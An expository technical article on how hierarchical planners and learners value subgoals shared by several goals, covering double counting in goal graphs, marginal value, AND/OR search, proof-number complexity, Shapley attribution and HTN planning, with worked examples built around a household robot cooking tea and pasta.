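# How hierarchical agents value subgoals that serve several goals at once

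## Goals, subgoals and two kinds of sharing

In artificial intelligence, a goal is a description of a state of the world that an agent tries to bring about. Agents seldom reach a distant goal in one move, so designers often build them to work hierarchically. A hierarchical agent breaks a goal into smaller goals, called subgoals, and keeps dividing these until it reaches actions it can carry out directly. One subgoal often serves several larger goals at once. The agent then needs a way to decide how much that subgoal matters, including how much effort to spend on it, what to give up for it, and when to abandon it.

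A household robot must make tea and cook pasta. Both need boiled water. The tea also needs leaves in the pot, and the pasta needs a packet from the larder. The kettle is large enough for both, so the robot can boil it once. Nobody in the house wants boiled water for its own sake, so if the owner cancels both the tea and the pasta, the robot has no reason to switch the kettle on.

Here, boiled water is a subgoal with two parent goals, meaning that the agent pursues it for the sake of two other goals. In the mailing-list post *Re: ethics is knowable*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) stressed that "parent" and "child" name relations between goals. Boiled water is both a child of the tea and the parent of a full kettle. A root goal is at the top of the hierarchy, and the agent does not pursue it for the sake of any other goal in that hierarchy. This is a weaker notion than what philosophers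 call an end in itself. The owner may want tea only to stay awake, but tea is still a root goal for the robot because the robot's hierarchy stops there.

### Trees and graphs

The simplest way to draw such a hierarchy is as a goal tree, in which every subgoal has exactly one parent. Trees are common in practice. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which the agent keeps a store of beliefs and picks ready-made plans to pursue its goals. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes the goal-plan tree as a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms. Broadly, a node in the tree either requires the agent to carry out all of its children or lets the agent choose one of them.

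Software engineers use nearly the same structure to work out what a new system is for. In the version that van Lamsweerde (2001) reviews in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, an "AND" link connects a goal to a set of subgoals that together are enough to achieve it, and an "OR" link connects it to alternative sets, any one of which is enough. Engineers find a goal's subgoals by asking how the system could meet it, and find higher-level goals by asking why it is there.

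In a tree, each subgoal has only one parent, the goal it serves. But the kitchen robot boils water for both the tea and the pasta, so boiled water needs two parents. A structure that allows several parents is a goal graph, or more exactly a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs from a parent to a child, and "acyclic" means that no chain of links leads from a goal back to itself. A subgoal with two or more parents is a shared subgoal. Filling the kettle is not a shared subgoal in this sense, because its only parent is boiled water, but both root goals still depend on it.

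Copying shared subgoals turns a goal graph into a tree. For example, boiled water appears once under tea and once under pasta. Either drawing can be used to check whether the robot knows a way to make tea. But adding up the effort for every step in the tree gives too high a total, because the tree contains two boilings and the robot will do only one.

Drawing shared subgoals as a graph does not settle how many times to count their cost either. Martelli and Montanari (1973), in *Additive AND/OR Graphs*, treated their graphs as folded trees. A program works out the cost of a common subproblem once, which saves computing time, but adds that cost to the total each time the subproblem occurs. The total is correct if each occurrence is a separate piece of work. But if the robot boils one kettle for two goals, the total includes a second boiling that never happens.

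### Shared achievement and shared procedure

The most important distinction in the subject is whether two uses are one piece of work or two, and the word "sharing" covers both cases. In a shared achievement, completing a subgoal once serves several parent goals, as boiling one kettle serves both tea and pasta. In a shared procedure, the agent runs the same routine separately for each parent goal. The robot uses the same navigation routine to drive to the tea cupboard and later to the larder, so it learns or stores the routine once but makes two trips.

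*Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (Yang, Nau and Hendler, 1992) gives a small example of shared achievement. John lives one mile from a bakery and one mile from a dairy, and the two shops are a mile and a half apart. A planner that handles bread and milk separately sends John on two round trips, a total of four miles. Merging the plans lets him drive directly from one shop to the other, so a single trip out and a single trip home serve both purchases, and the total falls to three and a half miles.

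Yang and colleagues count a set of actions as mergeable only if the merged action costs less than the separate ones together. Even then, a particular plan may prevent the merger. If one action must come before some step and the other must come after it, the two cannot be merged. In the kitchen, suppose that the robot may not start the pasta until the owner has finished the tea. By then the water is cold, and the robot has to boil it again. The goals and the stated subgoal are the same as before, but achieving the subgoal once no longer serves both goals. This kind of sharing depends on the whole plan, including its timing, so a list of goals and their requirements is not enough to identify it.

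Sharing also changes which plans are good. Yang and colleagues point out that the most efficient plan for one goal may not be part of the most efficient joint plan, because a less efficient plan may merge better with the plans for the other goals. A microwave might be the most efficient way to heat water for one cup, but the robot should use the kettle if it has to boil water for pasta in the kettle anyway.

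Shared procedures come mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls support for "subtask sharing" critical. For example, a simulated taxi should learn to navigate once and use that skill both to fetch a passenger and to deliver one. Dietterich's task graph is a directed acyclic graph, like the graph of the kitchen goals, but its links mean that one routine can call another, and each call runs that routine afresh.

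The two kinds of sharing raise different questions of value. Tea and pasta both depend on the same completed subgoal, boiling the kettle, so it seems that the subgoal should get some of its importance from each. The question is whether to simply add the two amounts.

The navigation routine does not raise this puzzle, because each trip takes its own effort and brings its own benefit. The difficulty is that one routine may not suit all its callers. Dietterich notes that in many robot navigation problems, the choice of route does not depend on what the robot is carrying. In those cases, one routine can serve every errand. But the choice does depend on the load if the robot sometimes carries a full pan of boiling water. The shortest route crosses a raised doorstep, which is fine with a packet of pasta but bad with the pan. A routine trained on all errands together may then learn a compromise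 that is best for none of them.

### Reward, value and options

Saying how much a subgoal matters takes a few terms from reinforcement learning. The agent finds itself in some state of the world, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to the policy, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. The Bellman equation ties these together. In the notation of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, slightly shortened, it reads

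$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$, $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. A state's value is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Writing this equation for every state gives a system that has exactly one solution in the standard discounted case, and many learning methods approach that solution step by step.

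Suppose the robot's designer rewards serving tea and serving pasta, but not having hot water. Under a sensible policy, the state in which the kettle has just boiled still has a high value, because both rewards are a few steps ahead and the equation counts them in the value of earlier states. The designer rewards only the outcomes they care about directly, but states that lead to those outcomes also have value.

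An observer can easily confuse goals with subgoals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is an end for her. Or she may dislike them and eat them only as a means to health. To please her, the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

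A state value is a forecast of the rewards that will actually arrive, so the value of the state with the boiled kettle includes the reward for the tea once and the reward for the pasta once, however many links connect them in a goal graph. A designer who assigns numbers to the goals in a graph and passes them down the links risks counting the same reward twice.

The worth of a subgoal is its marginal value, which is how much root-goal value the agent would lose if it could not achieve the subgoal at all. State values don't measure this directly. A state's value includes all future rewards, even those for chores that have nothing to do with the kettle. And if boiling water is easy, the state just before the water boils is worth almost as much as the state just after, so comparing them could make boiled water seem unimportant. If the robot can't boil water and has no other source of hot water,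 it loses the value of both the tea and the pasta. If the house also has a boiling-water tap, it loses very little.

A learner that weighs every small movement separately struggles with distant rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, contrasts this "flat" learning with hierarchical learning, in which the agent chooses a skill or subgoal and leaves lower-level control to carry it out. Hierarchical learning can also fail if the subgoals are bad or the lower-level skills are poorly trained.

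Such a skill is usually called an option. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a policy, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. Their option for opening a door consists of a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a test for whether the door is open, and a restriction to states in which a door is present. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so a higher level can choose between long and short courses of action in the same way. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, still uses essentially this definition. The robot's routines for navigating and for boiling a kettle are both options. The kettle can therefore involve both kinds of sharing, because the robot stores one routine for boiling it and can sometimes run that routine once for two dishes.

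A planner starts from a model of what each action requires and changes, so it does not have to learn by trial. It searches for a plan that reaches the goal, preferably at low cost. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner searches by refinement. As *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes it, the planner receives a starting state and a sequence of tasks, then uses methods supplied in advance to split each task into simpler ones until only executable actions remain. This basic procedure does not assign numerical values to subtasks. A designer can introduce numbers by adding costs to the actions and asking for the plan with the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, "planning" means using a model of the world to compute values, much as with the Bellman equation, and to improve the policy.

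### Deserved, excess and detached weight

A subgoal's weight is the number or priority inside an agent that determines how many resources the agent will devote to the subgoal or how much it will give up for it. What weight should a shared subgoal get, and do the weights that real planners and learners give it grow beyond what the root goals justify?

A large weight on a subgoal is deserved when many goals really do depend on it, so a large weight alone is not a sign of error. A household robot, for example, needs a charged battery for every errand it runs, so its weight on recharging should be large and should rise as its owner adds errands.

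Excess weight is any value an agent gives a subgoal beyond its marginal value. One source is neglect of alternatives, as when the robot guards its kettle as if there were no boiling-water tap. Another is double counting. A reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong warns that the sum of all the instrumental values in a web of causes has no clear meaning, because some value may be counted more than once. Double counting can also happen at a single subgoal. Suppose that tea and pasta are both indispensable parts of one dinner for a guest. If the robot counts the full value of the dinner once through the tea and again through the pasta, it values boiled water at twice the value of the dinner, although it can lose at most one dinner by not boiling the water.

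Detached weight is the weight that remains on a subgoal after the agent has dropped its parent goals. Normally none should remain. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky describes someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, and takes the keys out again. In *Goals and Meta-Goals* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses the term "subgoal alienation" for the failure to drop a subgoal in this way. His example is people who take a dull, well-paid job to save up for something else, gradually lose interest in the something else, and keep the job as an end in itself. LessWrong's *Subgoal Stomp* describes a closely related failure, in which the subgoal replaces the goal it served.

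Goertzel adds that some of these people may have wanted the money all along. The same doubt applies to any test of whether a subgoal has detached from its parent goals, and it is greater when several goals share the subgoal. If the owner cancels the tea and the robot keeps boiling water, it may still be making the pasta. Persistence is evidence that the subgoal's weight no longer depends on its parents only if every parent goal is gone, including any the observer did not know about.

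Excess and detachment can also occur separately. A robot might count the guest's dinner twice but still switch off the kettle when the guest cancels, because it recalculates every weight from its current root goals. Another might give boiled water exactly its marginal value for months, then keep boiling the kettle out of habit in an empty house. The worry that widely shared subgoals gain too much weight and then stop depending on the goals they serve therefore contains two claims, and evidence of double counting is not by itself evidence of detachment.

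## Formal analysis: what a shared subgoal is worth in a goal graph

Whether an agent double counts at a shared subgoal depends on how the parent goals combine, which small numerical examples are enough to check. The kitchen and diamond calculations below are original and use invented numbers. Calculations from published work are labeled with their source.

### The kitchen in numbers

Suppose that tea is worth 10 to the owner and pasta is worth 6. Boiling the kettle uses time and energy worth 3. The remaining work for each, mostly fetching the tea leaves or the packet of pasta, uses time and energy worth 2. The owner values each whether or not the other arrives.

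If the robot plans with a goal tree, boiled water appears twice, and so does its cost. Tea brings in 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 and pasta brings in 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, for a total of 6. With a goal graph, the robot pays for one boiling:

$$10 + 6 - 3 - 2 - 2 = 9$$

The difference of 3 comes from counting the cost of boiling twice. An error like this can also change what the robot does. Suppose that the kettle is old and boiling costs 9. In the tree, tea has a net value of −1 and pasta −5, so the robot makes neither. In the graph, the two dishes share one boiling and have a combined net value of 3, so the robot makes both. Double counting a shared subgoal's cost therefore makes the robot neglect the subgoal, whereas double counting its benefit makes the robot overvalue it.

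Once the water is hot, the robot can use it to make tea for a gain of 8 and pasta for a gain of 4. Without hot water, it gains nothing. The boiled water itself is therefore worth 12 before subtracting the 3 for boiling it, and 9 after. The first figure is often more useful, because it is the most the robot should be willing to give up for hot water.

Suppose there is also a tap that can run boiling water into the pasta pan at a cost of 1, but can't reach the teapot. If the kettle breaks, the robot can't make tea but can still make pasta, for a gain of 4 − 1 = 3. Water from the kettle is now worth 12 − 3 = 9 before subtracting its cost, although it still has two parent goals.

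If the tap can also reach the teapot, and a single charge of 1 covers both dishes, then water from the kettle is worth only 1. In that kitchen the tea leaves are worth 10 before subtracting the charge for fetching them, although they have only one parent goal. A subgoal's value depends on how much each parent would lose without it and what else could take its place, so the number of parents alone does not determine it.

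### When path sums fail

Working out a new plan for every subgoal that might fail takes a lot of computation. A quicker method is to put a number on each root goal and pass it down the links. The designer gives each link a weight, which is the fraction of the parent's worth that depends on the child, and adds up whatever arrives at the child:

$$P(s) = \sum_{p} w_{p,s}\, P(p)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the path sum for subgoal $s$, the sum runs over its parents $p$, and $w_{p,s}$ is the weight on the link. For a root goal, $P$ is what the goal is worth. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the same result as multiplying the weights along each path from a root goal to $s$ and adding the products.

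This gives the correct answers in the kitchen example because the owner values the two dishes independently. Boiled water gets 8 from the tea and 4 from the pasta, for a total of 12. When the tap that reaches only the pasta pan is available, a broken kettle would reduce the value of the pasta by only 1, so boiled water gets 8 + 1 = 9.

The method can fail when two paths from the same root goal meet at a lower subgoal. Take a diamond-shaped graph in which a root goal worth 10 depends on A and B, and both need S. If S fails, A and B fail and the agent loses 10, so the marginal value of S is 10. The designer calculates the path sum for S by adding the full marginal values of A and B, since neither is possible without S.

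| How A and B serve the root goal | Marginal value of A | Marginal value of B | Path sum for S | Marginal value of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes 5 independently | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The root goal needs both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The middle row is the guest's dinner, where losing either dish spoils the whole meal. In the bottom row, the owner wants one hot drink before going out, and either tea or cocoa will do. Losing one drink alone does no harm because the other is still available. The path sum for boiled water is therefore zero, so a robot that relied on this sum would do nothing to protect its only kettle.

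These errors grow when diamonds follow one another. Suppose the S of one diamond is the top of the next, and every diamond needs both of its middle subgoals. The path sum is 20 after the first diamond, 40 after the second and 80 after the third, because eight paths then lead from the root goal to the lowest subgoal and each carries the full 10. The lowest subgoal is still worth only 10, because the agent can't lose more than the root goal. A chain of subgoals doesn't have this problem, however long it is, because it has only one path down.

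This method therefore gives shared subgoals too much weight, but only in some goal graphs. Where the parent goals are substitutes for each other, it gives them too little.

Path sums are always right in linear models, where each quantity is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) states that in such a model, the total effect of one variable on another is its direct effect plus an indirect effect. The indirect effect is the sum, over all the other directed paths, of the product of the coefficients along each path. The first row of the table fits this pattern, but the other two don't, because a weighted sum can't express "both" or "either".

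Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, works out what replaces this sum in nonlinear models. In one example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If the doctor gives the drug but keeps the patient off aspirin, as before treatment, the drug does nothing. Pearl therefore says the drug has no "natural direct effect" on this patient, although the patient benefits from it in practice. The example has the same structure as a diamond that needs both of its middle subgoals. The drug is at the bottom, and recovery depends on both the drug's own action and the aspirin.

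Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Suppose the root goal in the diamond needs both A and B, and treat the path through A as the indirect effect and the path through B as the direct effect. Starting without S, switching on only the path through A gains 0. Starting with S in place, switching off only the path through B loses 10. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−10) = 10, which is correct. The path sum gives 20 because it adds two losses, each of which assumes that the other path still works. In a linear model, switching a path on gains exactly as much as switching it off loses, so adding the path effects gives the right total.

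### Slopes and losses

The figure of 20 is the correct answer to a different question. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula from Bauer (1974) for derivatives in a graph of calculations. The derivative of the output with respect to an earlier quantity is a path sum, which multiplies the derivatives along each path between the two and adds the products. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a neural network's output responds to small changes inside it, computes this sum without listing every path.

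To apply the formula to the diamond, let A, B and S vary in degree between 0 and 1. The root goal is worth 10·A·B, and A = B = S, so its value is $V = 10S^2$. The derivative has one term for each path:

$$\frac{dV}{dS} = 10B + 10A = 20S$$

At S = 1 the slope is 20. If the quality of the water falls by 0.01, the dinner's value falls from 10 to 9.801. This loss of about 0.2 is twice what it would be if only the tea were affected, because each dish gets a little worse and the two losses compound. But if S falls all the way to 0, the loss is 10, because the slope shrinks from 20 to 0 along the way and averages 10.

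If either A or B is enough, the value is $V = 10(A + B - AB)$. With A = B = S, the slope at S = 1 is 0, but reducing S from 1 to 0 still lowers the value by 10. For three diamonds in series that each need both middle subgoals, the value is $10S^8$. Its slope at S = 1 is 80, and reducing S from 1 to 0 again lowers the value by 10. These slopes equal the path sums.

Du and colleagues explain that a gradient, the slope in each direction, estimates the effect of a small change by using a straight-line approximation around the current point. That estimate suits a robot deciding how clean to keep the kettle, but a robot deciding whether to replace a broken kettle needs to know the total loss from not having a working one.

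The formula also needs care when S is a probability. Suppose the kettle has a 90 percent chance of working and nothing else can go wrong. Both dishes then arrive together 90 percent of the time, so the dinner has an expected value of 9. Using 0.9 × 0.9 as the probability would give an expected value of 8.1, which would be right only if each dish had its own kettle and the kettles failed independently.

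### Comparing the world with and without the subgoal

The direct way to find the marginal value of S is to plan twice, once with S available and once without it, and subtract:

$$M(S) = V(\text{with } S) - V(\text{without } S)$$

Each $V$ is the value of a whole state under the best plan from that state. It includes each root reward only once, so the number of paths can't affect the answer. The two plans already account for whether a goal needs both of its subgoals or either one.

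"Without" has to mean that the agent can't achieve the subgoal, not that it hasn't achieved it yet. Ignoring discounting, the original kitchen is worth 12 once the water has boiled, 9 just before, and 0 if the kettle is broken and there is no tap. The first two values differ only by the penalty of 3 for boiling the water. Subtracting the third value from the first gives the subgoal's correct value, 12.

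Substitutes need no special treatment. If the tap reaches only the pasta pan, the kitchen is worth 3 when the kettle is broken, so a working kettle is worth 12 − 3 = 9, as before.

Each marginal value is correct on its own, but adding them up over a graph can count the same value twice. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* traces this to how an event's instrumental value depends on its expected future. Two events can both get their value from the same later outcome.

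In the original kitchen, the robot would lose 9 if it could not fill the kettle, 9 if it could not boil the water, 8 without the tea leaves, and 4 without the packet of pasta. These losses add up to 30, but the best plan is worth only 9. The sum counts the value of the tea more than once, because making the tea requires both filling the kettle and boiling the water.

Economists met this problem in the nineteenth century. Carl Menger had proposed valuing a good used in production by how much output the owner would lose without it. Wieser, in *Natural Value* (1889), objected with an example of three goods that together yield 10. Used separately in other ways, they would yield 3 each. If the owner loses one of them, the other two can still bring in 6, so the loss is 4. By this method the three goods are worth 12 in all, yet they can yield at most 10. The best combination yields 1 more than the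 alternatives, and Wieser traced the excess to counting this surplus three times.

Wieser also complained that Menger's method would value the same good differently for two owners who differed only in that one had a better fallback plan. This difference is useful to a planning agent, since a robot with a boiling-water tap should spend less on protecting its kettle than a robot without one. Wieser was right that the losses Menger's method measures can't serve as shares of a total, but they are the right figures for deciding how much to spend on keeping each good.

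### AND/OR graphs and repeated costs

Planning with and without a subgoal requires a way to find the best plan. An AND/OR graph is a common way to represent the options. An AND node requires all of its children and an OR node requires only one. In a tree, the cheapest solution is easy to find by working upwards from the bottom. Dantas da Silva, Protti and Souza (2012), in *Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution*, give the rule:

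$$c(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ has no children} \\ \sum_{u} \left(\tau(v,u) + c(u)\right) & \text{if } v \text{ is an AND node} \\ \min_{u} \left(\tau(v,u) + c(u)\right) & \text{if } v \text{ is an OR node} \end{cases}$$

Here $c(v)$ is the cost of achieving node $v$, $u$ runs over its children, and $\tau(v,u)$ is the cost of the link between them. For the kitchen, the rule gives 5 for tea and 5 for pasta, so 10 for both. The actual cost is 7, because the robot boils the kettle once.

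The rule can also lead to a worse plan. Suppose heating water has a cost of 2 in the microwave for the tea, 2 in a pan for the pasta, and 3 in the kettle for both. If the robot minimizes the cost of each goal separately, it chooses the microwave and the pan, for a total of 4. It would find the kettle plan, which saves 1, only by considering both choices together.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) give a minimal example of the error in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*. A goal requires two subgoals, and one method achieves both at a cost of 2. Another method achieves only the first subgoal at a cost of 3, and a third achieves only the second at a cost of 4. The bottom-up rule adds the minimum cost of each subgoal and gets 4, because it counts the shared method twice. The true minimum is 2, since the agent needs to use that method only once.

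Martelli and Montanari use additive graphs, which count a shared subgoal each time it is used, so 4 would be their intended answer. They propose a top-down search method and a bottom-up one that extends Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and they prove that both find an optimal solution whenever a solution exists. "Optimal" here means having the lowest total under repeated counting, which suits shared procedures but can be the wrong standard for a shared achievement.

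The search method AO\* descends from this work. UT Austin's *The AO\* Algorithm* describes its steps. The program keeps a graph of what it has explored so far, with an estimated cost for each node. It follows the most promising links from the top until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded, and it adds that node's children. It then recalculates the estimated costs of the nodes above. An option's cost is the cost of its link plus the estimates for all the nodes it requires, and the program marks the lowest-cost option.

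When the cost estimate for a shared node changes, the program has to pass the change up through all of the node's parents. Otherwise a parent's out-of-date estimate may be too low, and the program may choose a worse solution. Passing the change up keeps the estimates consistent, but each parent's estimate still includes the shared node's full cost, so the program can count that cost more than once.

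A designer can avoid the double counting if the quantity of interest isn't additive. Gao (2021) points out in *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search* that the rule at AND nodes can use a maximum instead of a sum. Suppose the robot is estimating how long a dinner will take, and can do everything else while the kettle boils. If the kettle takes three minutes, both dishes get hot water after three minutes, so the maximum is also three minutes.

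Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The bottom-up rule gives correct answers even when subgoals are shared, if its operations meet two conditions. First, combining a number with itself must leave it unchanged, as with a maximum or minimum but not a sum. Second, adding unnecessary steps to a solution must never improve the result. Minimum time with parallel work meets both conditions, but total cost fails the first.

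### Why exact counting is hard

Finding the best solution to a goal graph is NP-hard in general when each shared subgoal is counted only once. This means that no known method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Dantas da Silva and colleagues credit Sahni (1974) with the first proof for AND/OR graphs under this counting rule.

The difficulty comes from combining sharing with choice. If every node is an AND node, the agent needs the whole graph and can add up each cost once. If every node is an OR node, the agent only has to find a shortest path, which is easy. Trees are easy too, because nothing is shared. With both sharing and choice, the best option for one subgoal depends on the options the agent picks elsewhere, as with the kettle and the microwave. Dantas da Silva and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if every link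 costs 1, no OR node has more than two options, and sharing occurs only at or just above the bottom of the graph.

One example is proof-number search, a method for working out who can win a game such as checkers. An OR node is proved if any one option works, while an AND node, such as a position where the opponent is about to move, is proved only if every option works. The proof number of a position is the smallest number of unresolved positions that the program would have to settle favourably to prove a win. The usual rule gives each unresolved position at the edge of the search a proof number of 1, then takes the minimum over the options at OR nodes and the sum at AND nodes.

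Players can often reach the same position by different sequences of moves, so the positions form a graph with shared nodes. Gao (2021), in *On Computation Complexity of True Proof Number Search*, gives an example in which two branches lead to the same unresolved position. Settling that position once would settle both branches, so the true number is 1, but the rule gives 2. The error can be much larger. In one family of lattice-shaped graphs made up of AND nodes, the true number is always 1, but the rule gives 20 for a graph of seven layers. In a more densely connected family, it gives $(n-1)!$ for $n$ layers, which is already 24 for five layers.

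These inflated numbers estimate the work a position requires, so they make an easy position look hard, and the program may put off examining it for a long time. Gao notes that the search still reaches the right result on acyclic graphs if it has enough time and memory. Over-counting here draws effort away from positions that depend heavily on sharing, rather than giving them excess weight.

Gao proves that computing the exact numbers is NP-hard by translating another hard problem, Boolean satisfiability, into a graph. A satisfiability problem asks whether a logical formula can come out true. The formula contains variables that are each true or false, and it is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is false or $x_2$ is true". To satisfy the formula, one choice of values has to make every clause true. The translation works as follows:

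1. The top of the graph is an AND node. It has one child for each variable and one child for each clause, and all of these children are OR nodes.
2. Each variable node has two children at the bottom of the graph, one for "true" and one for "false".
3. Each clause node links to those same bottom nodes, namely the ones that would make the clause true.

With $n$ variables, any proof needs at least $n$ bottom nodes, because each variable node needs one of its own two. If the formula is satisfiable, $n$ nodes are enough, because the nodes for a satisfying choice of values already include at least one for every clause. If the formula is not satisfiable, no consistent choice covers all the clauses, so the proof has to include both "true" and "false" for at least one variable, which takes more than $n$ nodes. Checking whether the exact proof number is $n$ therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable,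 so any quick way to compute proof numbers would also be a quick way to solve satisfiability problems.

One of Gao's examples has three variables and three clauses. Setting $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of $x_3$, so the true proof number is 3. The usual rule adds 1 for each variable and 1 for each clause, for a total of 6. It gives 6 for any formula with three variables and three non-empty clauses, satisfiable or not, because it doesn't account for which subgoals are shared.

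Computing exact marginal values is at least as hard as finding the cost of the lowest-cost plan. Suppose a root goal is valuable enough to justify any plan, and every plan requires an added zero-cost subgoal. The marginal value of this subgoal is the root goal's value minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan. A fast way to compute the marginal value would therefore also be a fast way to find that cost.

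This result concerns the worst case, and many real goal graphs are easier to analyse. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues speed up the calculation by separately analysing parts of a graph that connect to the rest only through their top node. For example, a robot's gardening may share nothing with its cooking. Still, exact counting takes so much computation that designers often use approximations, including planning heuristics that over-count shared costs and learning methods that pass reward through a graph of subtasks.

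### Dividing a shared cost or benefit

Marginal value answers the question of what the agent would lose. Sometimes a designer wants to divide a total, for example to report how much of the boiling cost belongs to the tea. The standard tool is the Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation. It considers every order in which the participants could join, records what each one adds on joining, and averages the results. For two participants A and B, the share of A is

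$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A,B) - v(B)\right]$$

where $v$ is the worth of whatever group is present, and $\varnothing$ is the empty group. The shares always add up to the total.

Boiling costs 3 whether the robot makes tea, pasta or both. Assigning each dish the boiling cost it would have alone gives a total of 6. Assigning each dish only the boiling cost it adds when the other is already planned gives a total of 0. The Shapley share is 1.5 for each dish. Subtracting it leaves a net value of 6.5 for tea and 2.5 for pasta, which add up to the correct total of 9.

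These shares can be a bad guide to which goals to drop. Suppose again that boiling costs 9, so each dish's share is 4.5. Pasta is worth 4 after its remaining work, so it appears to lose 0.5, and the robot might cancel it. But cancelling the pasta saves none of the boiling cost. It only gives up the pasta's 4, which leaves the tea with a net loss of 1. To decide, the robot needs the marginal boiling cost of adding pasta, which is 0.

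Benefits can be divided in the same way. In all three versions of the diamond, A and B each get a Shapley share of 5, the average of what each adds when it joins first and when it joins second. If both are necessary, A adds 0 when it joins first and 10 when it joins second, and if either is enough, it adds 10 when first and 0 when second. Passing these shares down gives S the correct value of 10 every time, even with several diamonds in a row.

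This repair works only because S is indispensable and no other subgoal gets a share of the value. In the original kitchen, suppose that boiled water, tea leaves and the packet of pasta divide the 12 that the two dishes are worth before the cost of boiling. Water and leaves split the tea's 8 equally, and water and the packet split the pasta's 4 equally, so the Shapley shares are 6 for the water, 4 for the leaves and 2 for the packet. Their marginal values are twice as large, at 12, 8 and 4. If the kettle breaks and a neighbour offers boiling water for 8, the robot should accept, because the water lets it gain 12. It would refuse if it valued the water at its Shapley share of 6.

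Shapley shares also become hard to compute as participants are added, because each one doubles the number of possible groups. *HiveMind* (2025) reduces the computation for teams of language-model agents whose outputs feed into one another. Its method, DAG-Shapley, uses the workflow graph to rule out groups that could not produce a final output, and it stores results that would otherwise need recalculating. In the kitchen example, boiled water, leaves and packet can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but only three can produce a dish, so the other five can be ruled out.

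A share also depends on what happens when a participant is missing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes an agent's contribution depend on the workflow that was actually carried out. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the individual steps of written skills for language-model agents and finds tightly coupled workflows especially difficult. Removing one intermediate step may stop the whole process, so the step gets a high score because of its position, even if it is not especially useful in itself. The loss might be small if the agent could replace the missing step, as the robot can replace its kettle with the tap, but a score from a fixed workflow does not account for that possibility.

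## Formal analysis: task sharing in hierarchical task network planning

The bottom-up cost rule for AND/OR graphs adds the cost of a second boiling that never happens. A standard hierarchical task network (HTN) planner puts the second boiling into the plan, so the robot actually boils the kettle twice.

### Refining tea and pasta by hand

In HTN planning, a primitive task is an action that the agent can carry out directly when its preconditions hold. A compound task is a larger activity, such as making tea. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) points out that the agent's goals are compound tasks to perform rather than states to reach. A method is one way to break a compound task into a network of subtasks.

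Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot writes three methods. To make tea, boil water, fetch the leaves and brew. To make pasta, boil water, fetch the packet and cook. To boil water, fill the kettle and switch it on. The planner then works as follows:

1. The network starts with two tasks, "make tea" and "make pasta", in no fixed order.
2. The planner replaces "make tea" with "boil water", "fetch leaves" and "brew tea".
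3. It replaces "make pasta" with "boil water", "fetch packet" and "cook pasta". The network now contains six tasks, and two of them have the name "boil water".
4. It replaces each "boil water" with "fill kettle" and "switch on kettle". All eight remaining tasks are primitive.
5. It puts the eight actions in an order that the robot can execute.

With the original kitchen figures, this plan costs 10, although 7 would be enough.

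### Why the second boiling stays

*Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) defines a task network as a partially ordered multiset of task names, so the same task can appear more than once and the order of some tasks can be left open. The planner can change the network only by fixing the order of two tasks or by replacing a compound task with the subtasks from one of its methods. Neither change removes a "boil water" task without putting its steps into the plan.

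The planner also cannot detect that the water is already hot. In the standard formalism a compound task is only a name, as Bercher, Höller and colleagues (2016) explain in *More than a Name?*. They study variants in which compound tasks have preconditions and effects, so that "boil water" could have the effect "there is hot water". This helps a designer check that a method does what its task is meant to do. But the planner still has to decompose every compound task, so the plan still includes the second boiling.

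If methods may have preconditions, a designer can prevent the repeated boiling by hand, by adding a method for "boil water" that has no subtasks and applies only when there is already hot water. But the designer has to foresee every case of sharing and write such a method for each.

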